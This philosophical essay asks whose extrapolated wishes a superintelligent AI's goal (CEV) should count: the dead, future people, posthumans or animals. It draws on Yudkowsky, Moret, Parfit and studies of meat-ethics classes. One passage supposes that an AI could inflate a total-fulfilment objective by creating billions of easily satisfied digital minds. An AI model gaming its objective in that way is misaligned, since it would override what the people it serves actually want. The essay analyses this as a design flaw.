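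The Greeks' love of glory may also have more than one source. A soldier who wants to die in battle because he expects the gods to reward him may be wrong about the gods. Another soldier may think a short, famous life is better than a long, obscure one, and it is hard to think of a fact that would change his mind.

Yudkowsky's story depends on idealized Greeks wanting something reasonably good. If they still wanted everyone to die gloriously, building a CEV would not have helped. So the more the story persuades you, the more reason you have to expect idealized people from distant times to agree with us, and the less it should matter whether the dead have a say. However, a Greek CEV could be far better than endless war and still keep some gladiators, in which case the Greeks would not completely agree with us.

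Even complete agreement would not mean that the Greeks had adopted *our* present views. In the 2004 essay, al-Qaeda's programmers expect everyone to accept Islam after enough extrapolation. The Greeks might be just as confident that idealized modern people would come to value glory again.

### A merchant who paid for masses

In medieval Europe, rich people often left land or money to pay priests to say masses for their souls for ever. They believed that most souls suffered in purgatory before reaching heaven, and that masses shortened the suffering. Suppose an English wool merchant called Walter makes such a gift in 1400. Every day a priest says a mass for him and speaks his name, until the 1540s, when Parliament abolishes these foundations and the Crown takes their property.

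If purgatory doesn't exist, the masses Walter wanted can't relieve his suffering. An idealized Walter would know this and have no reason to want them for that purpose. He is like Fred, who asked for box A because he thought it held the diamond, except that no alternative would give Walter what he was after.

Walter might still want other things he had hoped to get from the masses. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who won't hate anyone. He later learns that such beings are a myth, but his wish to be free of hatred grows stronger. Walter may similarly want people to remember his name, or to respect the terms of his gift even if they think them pointless.

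These wishes could make Walter's ranking different from everybody else's even if he agreed with them about morality. He would prefer a future in which somebody says his name each day to an otherwise identical future in which nobody does. Most other people wouldn't care. His wish is about himself, like each king's wish to have Milan. One name a day would be easy for an AI to arrange, but Walter's original request would take a lot of labor if everyone made it. If 100 billion dead people each wanted a private half-hour mass every day, the masses would require more than six billion priests working eight hours a day.

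The wish to be remembered might not survive idealization either. Lam argues in *Is it Moral to Respect the Wishes of the Dead* that we honour dead people's wishes partly because we are afraid of disappearing without leaving any influence, and he calls the practice vain and narcissistic. As a medieval Christian, Walter would probably have thought vanity a sin. If the AI made him more the person he wished he were, he might stop caring about his name. The Greek soldier who admired fame would not have that reason to stop caring about his. Two people could begin with the same wish and disagree after idealization because they had different ideas of a good character.

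The living could respect Walter's gift without giving him a say. Smolensky, a law professor, thinks people have an innate desire to honour the wishes of the dead, even when doing so goes against their own interests. Lam thinks self-interest is part of the explanation, because people who keep up the custom can hope others will later honour their wishes. This motive might weaken in the future CEV is meant to bring about. Yudkowsky gives ageing and death as an example of a rule of nature he would like to reverse, and people who no longer expected to die would have less to gain from a custom of honouring wills. Walter would then have to rely on the less selfish desire Smolensky describes.

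### Can anything still be good or bad for the dead?

Someone who cares about Walter's wishes might think Walter has a claim to a say only if what happens now can be good or bad for him. *Posthumous Harm* (Heathwood 2025) surveys the philosophical debate about this, assuming there is no afterlife. Hedonists think that only experiences are good or bad for us in themselves, so nothing that happens after we die can harm us. Other philosophers think it is bad for us when we don't get what we want, even if we never find out. This view implies that a family harms a man by burying him when he wanted to be cremated.

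One objection is that after death there is no one left to harm. In the 1970s the philosopher Joel Feinberg replied that a person's interests could outlast the person and be harmed themselves. He gave up this view in 1984 because it made each interest sound like "a little person in its own right". He came to agree with George Pitcher, who argued in the same year that the victim is the person who was once alive.

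*George Pitcher on the Misfortunes of the Dead* (Hauskeller 2017) retells Pitcher's example of the philosopher George Berkeley, whose son William died at fourteen. Suppose William had a genetic condition that made his early death inevitable. Pitcher thinks that having a son who was going to die young was a misfortune for Berkeley, even if he didn't know it, and would have been even if he had died before William. In the same way, when the Crown took Walter's land, it made it true that Walter had been paying for masses that would not last.

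Hauskeller objects that Pitcher's view either makes the future inevitable or lets it change the past. He imagines someone destroying his philosophical masterpiece after his death. Two hundred years later, a secret copy turns up and makes him famous, and a thousand years after that everyone has forgotten him. If Pitcher is right, his life seems to turn out bad, then good, then bad again, all after his death. Hauskeller thinks we can wrong the dead, for example by breaking a promise to them, but cannot harm them.

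Heathwood doesn't think Pitcher's view requires the future to change the past. Suppose Mia smokes a cigarette and says it is her last, but smokes another five years later. She has made it false that the earlier cigarette was her last, without causing anything to happen five years earlier. James Stacey Taylor, a critic of posthumous harm, accepts this kind of example but thinks defenders of posthumous harm still have to show that harm works the same way. Heathwood replies that it does if having a frustrated desire is bad for you while you have it. Burying a man can make it true that his earlier desire for cremation was frustrated.

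He finds it harder to decide which past desires matter. In an example from the philosopher Richard Brandt, a six-year-old decides that he wants to ride a roller coaster on his fiftieth birthday. If he no longer wants to when he is fifty, there seems no reason to make him. The dead no longer want anything, so perhaps we can ignore their old wishes too. Walter's wish may seem different, because he wanted the masses to continue whether or not he was still around to want them. But the boy might also have insisted on riding at fifty even if he had changed his mind, and ignoring him still seems harmless.

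Designers would face a similar problem if they put Walter in the base. They can extrapolate living people from their present selves, but for Walter they would have to choose which age to start from. He may have cared mostly about horses at twenty and mostly about his soul at sixty. The choice wouldn't matter if all idealized humans agreed, but otherwise it could affect what the idealized Walter wanted.

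Taylor (2012), in *Death, Posthumous Harm, and Bioethics*, rejects posthumous interests altogether. He argues that events after your death can't affect you, so nobody can harm or wrong you once you are dead. If he is right, leaving Walter out of the base can't be unfair to him. The designers could still include him because they valued his judgement or because living people wanted him there.

If Pitcher is right, the dead may have a much stronger claim. Bengtson (2020) argues in *Dead People and the All‐Affected Principle* that if everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, the dead should too, because people can harm them or affect them legally. A base of only living people would then leave out most of the humans with a claim to be in it.

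But posthumous interests may not justify a say in everything. Heathwood discusses an example of Derek Parfit's in which you meet a sick stranger and strongly hope that he recovers. He does, but you never hear about it. It seems odd that his recovery would make your life go better, so Parfit suggests counting only desires about your own life. By that standard, Walter has an interest in his name and his bequest. He probably has none in how people settle distant planets, but a place in the base would give him influence over that too.

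Pitcher's argument is also about desires that Walter actually had. Walter wanted masses, even if an idealized Walter would not. So the argument seems to support paying the priests at least as much as it supports extrapolating Walter. To defend putting him in the base, you would have to add that what matters is what he *would* have wanted if he had known more.

Even if all idealized humans agreed, the fairness of the designers' reasons would still depend on who is right in this debate. If Bengtson is right, designers who exclude the dead deny them a say they are entitled to, even if the dead get everything they would have voted for. If Taylor is right, no one remains after death to be treated unfairly.

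### Rebuilding a lost mind

Designers would have to find out what the dead were like before including them. For a living person, Yudkowsky suggests that the AI could use a complete readout of the brain or an approximate model of the mind. Most of the dead have no surviving brain to read. Szilard left letters and books, and Walter left a will, but the man who ploughed Walter's fields may have left no record.

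The AI would have to fill the gaps with what it knew about other people, mostly from studying the living. This could produce agreement whether or not the dead would really have agreed. Suppose idealized living people would give lasting fame a value of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, while idealized Greeks would give it 0.8. The surviving records correctly point to 0.8, but they are so sparse that the AI gives them only a tenth of the weight and relies on living people for the rest. Its estimate for the Greeks is

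0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26.

The real difference is 0.6, but in the AI's model it is only 0.06. For the ploughman, who left no records, the AI would use the value for living people and find that he agreed with them perfectly. Designers who took this agreement as evidence of human convergence would be reasoning in a circle.

A more careful AI would consider many ploughmen who might have lived, some of whom loved fame and some of whom didn't, and conclude that it couldn't predict what the real one would want. Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal gives less influence to wishes that are hard to predict, especially when they call for positive action. The ploughman would therefore have little effect on the result, but only because the AI didn't know what he wanted.

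The AI may not need to know each person in detail. Yudkowsky suggests that a very rough model based on little information might correctly predict some of what people want as a group. It seems safe to guess that medieval ploughmen would not have wanted the world turned into paperclips. But to show that adding the dead would make no difference, the AI would also have to know their views on questions where idealized people might disagree.

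Designers could test the method on living people by having the AI reconstruct someone from a few letters and official records, then comparing the result with a detailed model of that person's brain. If the reconstruction was poor, they would have good reason not to trust the method for the dead. Success would be less reassuring, because an AI that fills gaps with the habits of living people should guess best about the living.

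## Future people

An AI can't change who lived in the past, but almost everything it does will affect who is alive in the year 2300 and how many people there are. Designers who want future people to have a say therefore can't list the members of the extrapolation base before extrapolating.

### People who owe their existence to a choice

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* retells Derek Parfit's example of a fourteen-year-old girl who decides to have a child. Her son has a bad start in life, and most people think she should have waited. But if she had waited several years, she would have had a different child, from a different egg, and her son would never have existed. If his life is worth living, it is hard to see how her decision was bad for him or anybody else. Parfit called this the *non-identity problem*.

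Large policies have this effect on everyone because they change who meets whom and when couples conceive. Parfit asked how many of us could truly claim that we would exist even if nobody had invented railways and cars. He thought that three centuries after a community chose between two economic policies, nobody living there would have existed under the other policy. A superintelligent AI would probably change people's lives at least as much as the railways did.

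The philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö (2007), in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, concludes that beyond a few generations there are hardly any "necessary" people, who will exist whichever way a major decision goes. The others are either people who will exist because of what we decide or merely possible people, who would have existed if we had decided differently.

### Two populations that each like the policy that made them

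Suppose the AI has to choose between two policies. Under policy P, much of the Earth stays wild and the population reaches 10 billion. Under policy Q, there are cities nearly everywhere and the population reaches 20 billion, none of whom would exist under P. Each of these people, once idealized, prefers the policy under which they would exist.

The designers have told the AI to do what future people want. If it chooses policy P, there will be 10 billion people who approve, and if it chooses policy Q, there will be 20 billion. Either choice follows the instruction, so the instruction doesn't help the AI choose. The owners and tenants in the flats could at least all meet, but here one of the two groups will never exist. The instruction could also be impossible to follow, if the people under each policy would have preferred the other one.

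The designers could count everyone who might exist. Q would then win by 20 billion to 10 billion, but it would lose to any policy that would lead to 40 billion people who liked it. Tännsjö discusses a similar choice between ten billion very happy people and eleven billion whose lives are barely worth living. He thinks it would be wrong for the eleven billion to win just because there are more of them, and he considers giving more votes to people with more at stake.

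In the opening paper of Roussos and Bowman's *Studies on Climate Ethics and Future Generations* (2021), Arrhenius imagines that every possible future person has a guardian angel, who votes for whatever is best for that person. The weight of the vote depends on how much the person stands to gain or lose. The result depends on whether existing can be better for someone than never existing.

Suppose it can. Let each life under P contain 10 units of welfare and each life under Q contain 1. P's total is then 100 billion units and Q's is 20 billion. But if Q led to 200 billion such lives, its total would be 200 billion, twice P's. The angels always choose the future with the most total welfare, as total utilitarianism recommends. They therefore accept what Parfit called the *repugnant conclusion*, that an enormous population with lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller one with wonderful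 lives. They could also choose Q even if it were worse for everyone now alive. If 8 billion living people would each lose 10 units under Q, that would add 80 billion to P's total, but Q's would still be higher with more than 180 billion people.

Now suppose that existing can't be better or worse for a person than never existing. Then neither policy is better for people who would exist under only one of them, so their angels have no reason to vote either way, and the living will usually decide. So designers can't give possible people a say without taking a position on a disputed question in ethics.

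### Which agreement would help

Human convergence would solve the problem if it included every human who could exist. Suppose everyone who would live under P and everyone who would live under Q would rank P first. If the AI chose Q, the 20 billion people living under it would wish the AI had chosen P, so only P would have the approval of the people it led to. The AI would get the same answer from either population or from people alive today.

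This is a lot to ask of the people under Q, because they would have to prefer a future in which none of them exists. The girl's son might agree that she should have waited and still be very glad that she didn't. If he ranks futures partly by whether he and his friends are in them, his ranking will differ from other people's, much as the two kings' rankings differed over Milan.

Agreement among living humans would not be enough to settle who counts. Suppose all 8 billion of them rank P first, but people who grow up under Q learn to love crowds. Idealization would correct any false beliefs behind that preference, but these people might simply like cities. This seems even more likely if their parents selected embryos for a sociable temperament, or if engineers modified their brains.

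Values can also change without anyone planning it. In their essay for Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that altruists might save more and have more children than other people, so their values could spread even if they never persuaded anyone. Other values could spread in the same way. Suppose 1 percent of people want Q, have four children per couple and pass the wish on to all of them, while everyone else wants P and has two children per couple. After seven generations there will be 128 people who want Q for every 99 who want P.

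The living could use the same methods to make all their descendants share their ranking. Humans would agree from then on, but this would give nobody a new reason to think the ranking was right.

### Moret's two rules

Moret wants every future sentient being to have a say, and compares two rules for doing this. Under the first, the AI does whatever would best fulfil the extrapolated volitions of everyone who would exist after it acts. Moret rejects this rule because the AI could exploit it by creating huge numbers of digital minds that are very easy to satisfy.

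Suppose the best the AI can do for 8 billion humans is to fulfil their wishes to 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, for a total of 7.2 billion. It could instead create 800 billion minds whose only wish is for a certain lamp to stay on. If it leaves the lamp on, the total is 800 billion, even if the humans get nothing they want. Using the average instead of the total wouldn't prevent this, because the average would rise from 0.9 to 0.99.

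If the AI adds up fulfilment in this way, even complete agreement doesn't make the rule safe. Suppose all 30 billion people in the example of P and Q would value P at 1 and Q at 0.6. The 10 billion people under P would give P a total of 10 billion, while the 20 billion under Q would give Q a total of 12 billion. The AI would choose Q, although nobody who could exist prefers it. Agreement guarantees the same ranking from every base, but this rule compares a total from one base with a total from another, so a policy can win by enlarging its own base. (Here an average would give the right answer.)

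Moret prefers a second rule, under which the AI always serves the beings who exist at the time, and newcomers join the base as they appear. Moret concludes that this prevents the exploit. The AI gains nothing by creating lamp-lovers, because their wishes don't count until they exist. The present members won't ask for them either, since they know the lamp-lovers would join the base and take it over.

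This approach stops the AI from choosing its own electorate, but the present members still control who is created, and some might want more voters on their side. Suppose 4.4 billion people want X and 3.6 billion want Y, which is too little agreement for the AI to act. If the supporters of X could create 8 billion newcomers who also wanted X, they would have 12.4 billion votes out of 16 billion. The supporters of Y would foresee this and object. But an AI that does not act when people disagree might not stop the supporters of X, and the supporters of Y might start creating newcomers too.

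Idealized people would probably see the danger and agree to forbid this. Their agreement would then provide much of the protection that Moret attributes to the rule. Human convergence would make the rule even safer, because people who all wanted the same future would have no opponents to outvote.

Present members might also use their control to keep people out. Robert Goodin, in the first paper of Bowman's *Studies on the boundary problem in democratic theory* (2022), observes that people who can vote tend to resist giving others the vote, because it makes their own votes count for less. His example is the middle-class men who gained the vote in Britain in 1832 and were slow to share it. Under Moret's second rule, members can't deny a say to anyone who exists, but they can prevent people who would disagree with them from ever existing. They could also create beings who enjoy serving them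 and never complain, a possibility that worries MacAskill and Moorhouse. Such beings would have a say and would use it to support the arrangement.

The second rule is much better for beings who come into existence and suffer. If the living wanted to fill other planets with wild animals, for example, the animals would join the base as soon as they existed. Moret thinks the AI would then almost certainly prevent their suffering, because the animals would oppose it so strongly. But some decisions can't be reversed. In another of Parfit's examples, a community uses up its natural resources, lives slightly better for two centuries, and leaves later people much worse off. Under the second rule, those later people would have a full say once they existed, but only over the resources that remained.

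### How much the living care about the future

Seth Baum doubts that the living would look after future generations well enough, because people tend to value future events and future people less than present ones. He thinks there is "a strong likelihood" that the AI will give future generations' interests little weight unless its designers give those generations standing from the start. He is less worried about leaving out children, since their parents invest heavily in them.

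It is hard to say how much less people care about the future. Baum cites a review of 41 studies, which found discount rates from minus 6 percent to infinity. At 3 percent a year, a benefit a century from now counts for about a nineteenth of what it would today, and a benefit in 500 years counts for less than a two-millionth. At minus 6 percent, a benefit a century from now counts for nearly 500 times as much as it would today, and at an infinite rate, future benefits don't count at all.

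These studies were of real people, and idealized people might care more about future people. Someone who neglects people living in 2300 because he can't picture that time might stop once he can. But if idealized people all discounted the future at 3 percent a year, they would all agree to neglect people living in 2500.

Nobody can survey future generations or scan their brains, so Baum thinks that giving them standing would require somebody to vote as their proxy. The Earth should remain habitable for a few billion years, so the proxies could easily have more votes than everyone alive. Tännsjö objects that such representatives would not be accountable to the people they represented. There may also be no fact about what a future person wants if nobody has yet settled what that person's genes and upbringing will be. A medieval ploughman, by contrast, was a real person, so an AI could be wrong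 about what he wanted.

### Posthumans

Baum also considers *posthumans*, beings whom technology has enhanced so much that they are no longer human in the ordinary sense. He cites a poll in which most Americans opposed a range of enhancements, and suggests that humanity might prefer to stay as it is even after extrapolation. If only humans had standing, the AI might never let posthumans exist. If posthumans had standing before they existed, the AI could balance their desire to exist against humans' desire to remain human.

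This is like the choice between P and Q. Humans would be content with a world without posthumans, and posthumans would presumably be glad that posthumans existed. Moret's second rule would leave the decision to the beings who already exist.

Some of those beings are on the posthumans' side. A woman who wants to live for a thousand years with a perfect memory is alive now, so she already has a say. Idealization might also change what other people think of her plans. Idealized people would know so much more that they would be rather like posthumans themselves. They might be less hostile to enhancement than the Americans in the poll, though they could also prefer to stay human.

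### Can you wrong someone who never exists?

Suppose the living decide against posthumans, and none ever exist. Tännsjö would say that this isn't unfair to anyone. He finds it hard to believe that you can affect people by not bringing them into existence, so the all-affected principle doesn't entitle them to a say. He thinks the same is true of people who *will* exist in the distant future, because a different decision would have led to different people existing, rather than better lives for the same people. He still thinks it would be wrong to leave them dangerous nuclear waste, though he says this wouldn't wrong anyone in particular. He would have people who make decisions about the future look for the morally right answer rather than appoint representatives for future people.

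On the other side, Caspar Hare argues in *Voices from another world* (2007) against *moral actualism*, the view that only an action's effects on actual people determine whether it is right. Suppose the AI rejects a policy because it would lead to a billion people living in agony. Those people never exist, so on this view the agony they would have suffered was no reason to reject the policy. But if the AI had adopted it, they would have been actual people, and their agony would have been a very strong reason against it. Hare finds it absurd that an action's moral status could depend in this way on whether someone performs it. He also denies that nonexistence is morally neutral.

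In *What is Moral Actualism?*, Bax defends a version of the view on which we judge each action by how things go for the people who would exist if someone performed it, so we can condemn the policy that leads to agony. But if existing can be good for people, both P and Q could pass this test, since we would judge each by how things go for the people it led to.

Hare seems right that the AI should consider what would happen to people it might create. This is a reason to be concerned about them, but it doesn't show that they need a say. It is also unclear what giving all possible people a say would mean. For every possible posthuman who wants there to be more posthumans, there is another who wants there to be none. A base that included all of them would contain every opinion, and the result would depend on how the designers weighted them. The concern of existing people therefore seems at least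 as good as a say for those who will never exist. For example, that concern can lead living people to refuse to create a billion people in agony, even if those billion have no say.

For people who will exist, concern is a poorer substitute, because the living may gain at their expense. Moret's second rule gives them a say, but only after some of the most important decisions have been made. They lose nothing by arriving late if they would agree with the living once idealized, since they would have made the same decisions. But if they disagree, they can't get back the resources the living have used up.

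## Animals

Human convergence, if true, covers the merchant Walter, the man who ploughed his fields, and anyone who might plough them in 2300, but not the ox that pulled the plough.

Suppose all idealized humans agree that hens should live in large, warm barns where no fox can reach them. Their agreement shows only what humans want for hens. Idealized hens might want the same thing, or they might prefer to live in the woods despite the foxes, and the humans would agree just as completely either way. Well-informed humans would presumably know what the hens wanted and might let them have it, but humans would still be making the decision.

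### A base of all sentient beings

Moret calls the alternative *sentientist CEV*. The AI would aim for what all the sentient beings it could affect, present and future, would agree that they want if they had much longer to think about it in better conditions. Here, a being is sentient if it can have experiences that feel good or bad to it. The AI would build a detailed model of each animal's mind, improve the model's knowledge and reasoning, and look for wishes that the improved animals and people had in common. It would not alter the real animals' brains. The proposal is about which goal to give an AI, not about what makes actions right, so people can accept it whether or not they believe in moral truths.

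### Men only, or one chief executive

Moret argues against a humans-only base by comparing it with two smaller bases. In *men-CEV* the designers extrapolate only men, and in *CEO-CEV* they extrapolate only the chief executive of the laboratory that builds the AI. On reflection, the men or the chief executive might want to give everyone else's interests the same weight as their own. But they might not, and then everyone else would get only what the people in the base wanted them to have. Moret thinks this risk is a strong reason to prefer CEV to men-CEV or CEO-CEV. Animals face the same kind of risk under CEV, so Moret concludes there is also a strong reason to prefer sentientist CEV to CEV.

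If idealized humans all agreed, leaving women out of the extrapolation base would no longer be comparable to leaving out cows, because the agreement would protect women but make cows no safer. A base of men or of one chief executive would lead to the future that women would have chosen. Women could still object to the designers' reasons for excluding them, but they would not end up with a worse future.

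Someone who believes in human convergence therefore has no reason to fear the results of men-CEV, so comparing it with CEV won't make them worry about animals. But Moret's point about risk doesn't depend on that comparison. A narrow base is dangerous when its members might want something bad for outsiders, and human convergence would remove that danger for human outsiders but not for nonhumans.

Designers who are unsure about convergence should also treat the two cases differently. Suppose they think human convergence is 90 percent likely, and that if it is false, there is a 50 percent chance that idealized men would neglect women. The risk to women from men-CEV is then 5 percent. Suppose they also think there is a 30 percent chance that idealized humans would neglect animals, whether or not humans converge. More evidence for human convergence would then not reduce the risk to animals from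 CEV.

Moret has two reasons for thinking the risk to animals is high. People tend to care most about those who are close and similar to them, and animals are less similar to us than other humans are. People have also treated animals terribly for a small benefit, the taste of meat. Moret asks us to imagine a world in which men treated women as people now treat animals on factory farms, making them suffer all their lives and killing most of them before they grew up. Men-CEV would seem far more dangerous in that world than it does in ours. This is a good reason to worry, although the people who run factory farms and buy from them are not idealized, and most have probably thought very little about how the animals are treated.

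### A small chance of vast suffering

Moret's main argument is about *s-risks*, which are risks of far more suffering than there has ever been on Earth. People with a superintelligent AI might settle other planets and take wildlife with them, because they love nature or want to spread life. They might also spread life by accident, if their spaceships carried microbes that eventually evolved into animals. Moret thinks it plausible that most wild animals' lives contain more suffering than happiness. If so, a universe full of wildlife could be a catastrophe, even if the people who created it found it beautiful.

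Excluded humans are less likely than excluded animals to be left in misery in large numbers. To keep a large human population in misery, somebody would have to stop them from rebelling, improving their lives or deciding not to have children. Wild animals go on reproducing however bad their lives are, so their misery can continue without anyone maintaining it. People can also tell others that they are suffering. It is much harder to know whether an insect is suffering, so someone who would never knowingly cause suffering might cause a great deal of it.

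Even a small chance of such a future can matter. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a humans-only base would lead to a million planets with as much animal suffering as Earth has now. The expected suffering is the same as if a thousand such planets were certain.

But Moret admits that small chances of disaster also count against sentientist CEV. An AI that valued all kinds of minds would have more reason to create enormous numbers of them, and if it did, it might fail to notice that many were in pain. A mistake could also reverse the AI's goal, so that it did the opposite of what sentient beings wanted. And people who want a humans-only base might react with a backlash. Moret therefore claims only that we have strong reasons to prefer sentientist CEV if we could carry it out successfully, and thinks it unclear whether anyone should try.

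These doubts seriously weaken the argument from small chances. If a humans-only base has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe and an attempt at sentientist CEV has a 1 in 500 chance of causing an equally bad one, anyone who worries about animals should choose the humans-only base, and if the numbers are reversed, sentientist CEV. Nobody knows either number, or even which is larger.

### What would a squirrel want?

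A squirrel is digging for a nut under an oak, but a jay has taken that nut, and another is under a beech. If the squirrel knew this, it would dig under the beech. It is in the same position as Fred, who asked for the wrong box, and an AI could extrapolate the squirrel's volition at least this far.

The rest of Yudkowsky's formula is harder to apply to animals. It includes what we would want if we were more the people we wished we were. Fred might wish he were less hateful, but a squirrel presumably has no opinion about what sort of squirrel it ought to be. The formula also involves extrapolating our wishes as we would wish them extrapolated, and a squirrel has no wishes about that either. A very simple animal, such as a nematode worm, may have nothing to extrapolate, because more knowledge would not change what it wants.

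Designers could add language and the ability to reason to their model of a squirrel, but there are many ways to do this, and they could lead to different wishes. One improved squirrel might value privacy and a large store of nuts, while another might love company and think hoarding is childish. If nothing about the original squirrel makes one of these a more accurate extrapolation than the other, the original has no determinate extrapolated volition on these matters, and the designers would be choosing its wishes for it.

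Moret replies that humans can't work out their own extrapolated volitions either. The AI would have to add abilities to the model of a person too, so adding more of them to the model of a squirrel is the same kind of project. This reply is strongest for babies, who are in Yudkowsky's base even though, like squirrels, they have no opinions about moral reflection. But babies, unlike squirrels, normally grow up to be people who can reason, which gives the AI some idea of how to extrapolate their volitions.

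Moret accepts that nobody knows what idealized squirrels would want, but thinks that all sentient beings at least want to have good experiences and avoid bad ones. That should be enough to predict that a squirrel would be against torture, but not how it would want people to use a distant planet. If the AI acted only on clear wishes, squirrels would mainly influence decisions about their own pain and pleasure. Designers could get nearly the same result by telling the AI to give weight to squirrels' suffering, without extrapolating their wishes. This would protect squirrels better than relying on human concern, because the AI would have to count their suffering even if idealized humans didn't care about it.

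Even if the improved squirrel had definite wishes, it might be so different from the original that the wishes would no longer be the original squirrel's. Moret considers a similar objection by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks CEV would in effect replace humanity with an enhanced version designed by an AI. Moret answers that the AI would change only its models, and that even if it did enhance real animals, they could survive the process. On one theory of identity, an animal continues to exist as long as its body stays alive. On another, it needs psychological continuity, which it could have if the changes were gradual and it kept its old abilities, its memories and many of its basic desires.

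If a squirrel became a philosopher by very small steps, it might remain the same animal, which is a good answer to the worry that the squirrel would cease to exist. But the philosopher might still have little to tell us about what would be good for squirrels, because a being can survive a change and end up with wishes that are a poor guide to what it wanted before. For example, a boy who plans to ride a roller coaster on his fiftieth birthday may no longer want to when he turns fifty, even though he is the same person.

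### Foxes and ants

Some animals' wishes might be bad for others. Foxes want to eat rabbits, and idealized foxes might still want to. Moret replies that the rabbits would be in the base too. The desire to escape terrible suffering is probably the strongest that any sentient being can have, and a future with vast suffering would have vast numbers of victims with that desire. So Moret thinks predators' wishes have a negligible chance of leading to such a future. An AI could also offer the foxes something else to eat.

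The reply works well if the AI adds up the strength of everyone's wishes. It works less well if the AI acts only when there is broad agreement, because the foxes might be able to stop it from ending predation, just as an ungenerous human minority might block help for animals.

Nor does it deal with a less gruesome way in which animals could outvote people. There are about 20 quadrillion ants, or 2.5 million for every human. Designers could reduce an ant's weight because it may not be sentient, and again because its wishes are probably weak. Suppose they think there is a 1 percent chance that ants are sentient, and that a sentient ant's wishes would be a thousandth as strong as a person's. Each ant would then count for a hundred-thousandth of a person, and all the ants together would count for

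20,000,000,000,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 200 billion people.

This is 25 times the number of humans alive. If idealized ants wanted the Earth's resources to go mostly to ants, they could win the vote without wanting anybody to suffer. Moret thinks it implausible that the animals' strange wishes would harm us, because victims would object to extreme suffering, but this doesn't show that people would keep their cities. The AI might find a future that suited both people and ants, especially if the ants wanted little. Otherwise, as in the example of the 80 billion animals, the result would depend on a weight that human agreement can't supply.

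### Could a few people protect all the animals?

Even if giving animals a say is too difficult, human concern might protect them. Yudkowsky argues on Arbital that animals would need only a small number of human supporters. He has in mind Nick Bostrom's scheme of an imaginary parliament, in which each delegate has limited influence and can use more of it on the questions they care about most. People who feel strongly about animals could use much of their influence to protect them. Yudkowsky expects these supporters to win, since other people would have little to gain from hurting animals.

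Suppose 100 people have 100 points each. Five of them spend 60 points each on protecting animals, for a total of 300. The other 95 would find it slightly more convenient not to protect them and spend 3 points each against it, for a total of 285, so the animals are protected. But if the 95 spent 4 points each, their total would be 380 and the animals would not be protected. The argument therefore depends on nearly everyone else being almost indifferent.

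Yudkowsky's defence of a humans-only base also depends on idealized humans disagreeing, because it relies on a minority with special concern for animals to protect them. If human convergence is true, there is no such minority, and either all idealized humans want to protect animals or none do. Complete agreement might be more dangerous for animals than disagreement, since idealization could make even committed vegans think like everyone else and leave nobody to object.

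Rules that help a strong minority can also help a cruel one. In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with noticing a serious problem in Bostrom's scheme. The delegates bargain, and if they fail to reach a deal, one of them becomes dictator at random. Suppose 1 percent of people sincerely want everyone else to live in hell, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If there is no deal, everyone else has a 99 percent chance of heaven, worth 1, and a 1 percent chance of hell, worth −100. The average is

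0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01,

which is slightly worse than nothing. The others would do better to let the 1 percent have the entire future in return for a promise not to create hell. Yudkowsky agrees that designers must not use a random dictator as the starting point for bargaining. People who love animals would be especially easy to exploit in this way, because someone who wanted animals to suffer could probably do them much more harm than a kind person could do them good.

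Other people might be bad for animals without being cruel. In *CEV*, his critique of the proposal, Brian Tomasik points out that some people want to spread life through the universe regardless of suffering, and that others want to keep nature free from human interference. He hopes some of them would change their minds if they understood what their wishes implied, but he doesn't expect all of them to. He compares this to the dispute over abortion, in which some nonreligious people still disagree after long, hard thought. He has since become more sympathetic to CEV as a compromise between people with different values, though he still worries about the conclusions it might produce.

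In the discussion below Tomasik's essay, a commenter objects that people value hamburgers, not animal suffering, and that a friendly AI could make hamburgers without hurting any animals. This is a good reason to think idealized humans would get rid of factory farms. It applies less well to wild animals, because some people value the process that hurts them. Another comment quotes the environmental philosopher Ned Hettinger, who thinks that respecting nature means respecting its ways, including "painful killings for the purpose of life support".

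People defend predation for different reasons. Some think that without predators, herbivores would multiply, eat all the plants and starve. They might change their minds if an AI could keep the numbers stable in a kinder way. Others, perhaps including Hettinger, think that wild nature is valuable because it is wild. They care about the forest and its species, which is different from caring how each rabbit fares. If all idealized humans came to share this view, they would agree to protect nature, and predators would continue to eat rabbits alive.

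Giving the rabbits a say would help them because it would give them power, not because it would tell the humans anything new. Idealized humans would already know what being eaten is like for a rabbit, as far as anybody can know it. One commenter on Tomasik's essay worries that if the AI also extrapolated chickens, the result would include some important human values but also a lot of chicken feed. Another asks how we know that there *shouldn't* be a lot of chicken feed. The second commenter is right that choosing whose minds to extrapolate decides much of the answer in advance. But the first could reply that designers have to start with some set of minds, and that most people would prefer a starting set without chickens.

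### Does thinking about animals make people kinder to them?

Yudkowsky expects that if we ought to care about animals, we would come to do so after enough thought. Researchers have studied what happens when ordinary people think about animals for about an hour, though nobody can observe idealized people.

Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, divided 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes at a Californian university into two groups. One group read an article arguing that it is wrong to eat factory-farmed meat, discussed it for 50 minutes, and could also watch a short film with footage from factory farms. The other group did the same kind of work on giving to charity. In an anonymous questionnaire afterwards, 43 percent of the first group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 percent of the second.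 Campus food receipts for 495 of the students showed that the first group also bought less meat after the class. Schwitzgebel had predicted no detectable change in purchases, because philosophy professors are much more likely than other professors to say that eating meat is bad but report eating it about as often.

All the teaching assistants who led the meat discussions were vegetarians, so the students may have been responding to them more than to the arguments. *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer 2023) reports a second experiment, in which most of the assistants were not vegetarians and only half of the 730 students were shown the film. The share who thought eating factory-farmed meat was unethical rose from 37% to 54%, whether or not they had seen the film. Meat purchases fell by about the same amount among students with vegetarian and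 non-vegetarian assistants.

The table gives the percentage of larger purchases, costing at least $4.99, that contained meat.

| Students | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First study, meat ethics | 52% | 45% |
| First study, charity | 52% | 52% |
| Second study, reading and discussion with film | 51% | 37% |
| Second study, reading and discussion without film | 50% | 47% |
| Second study, no instruction | 52% | 53% |

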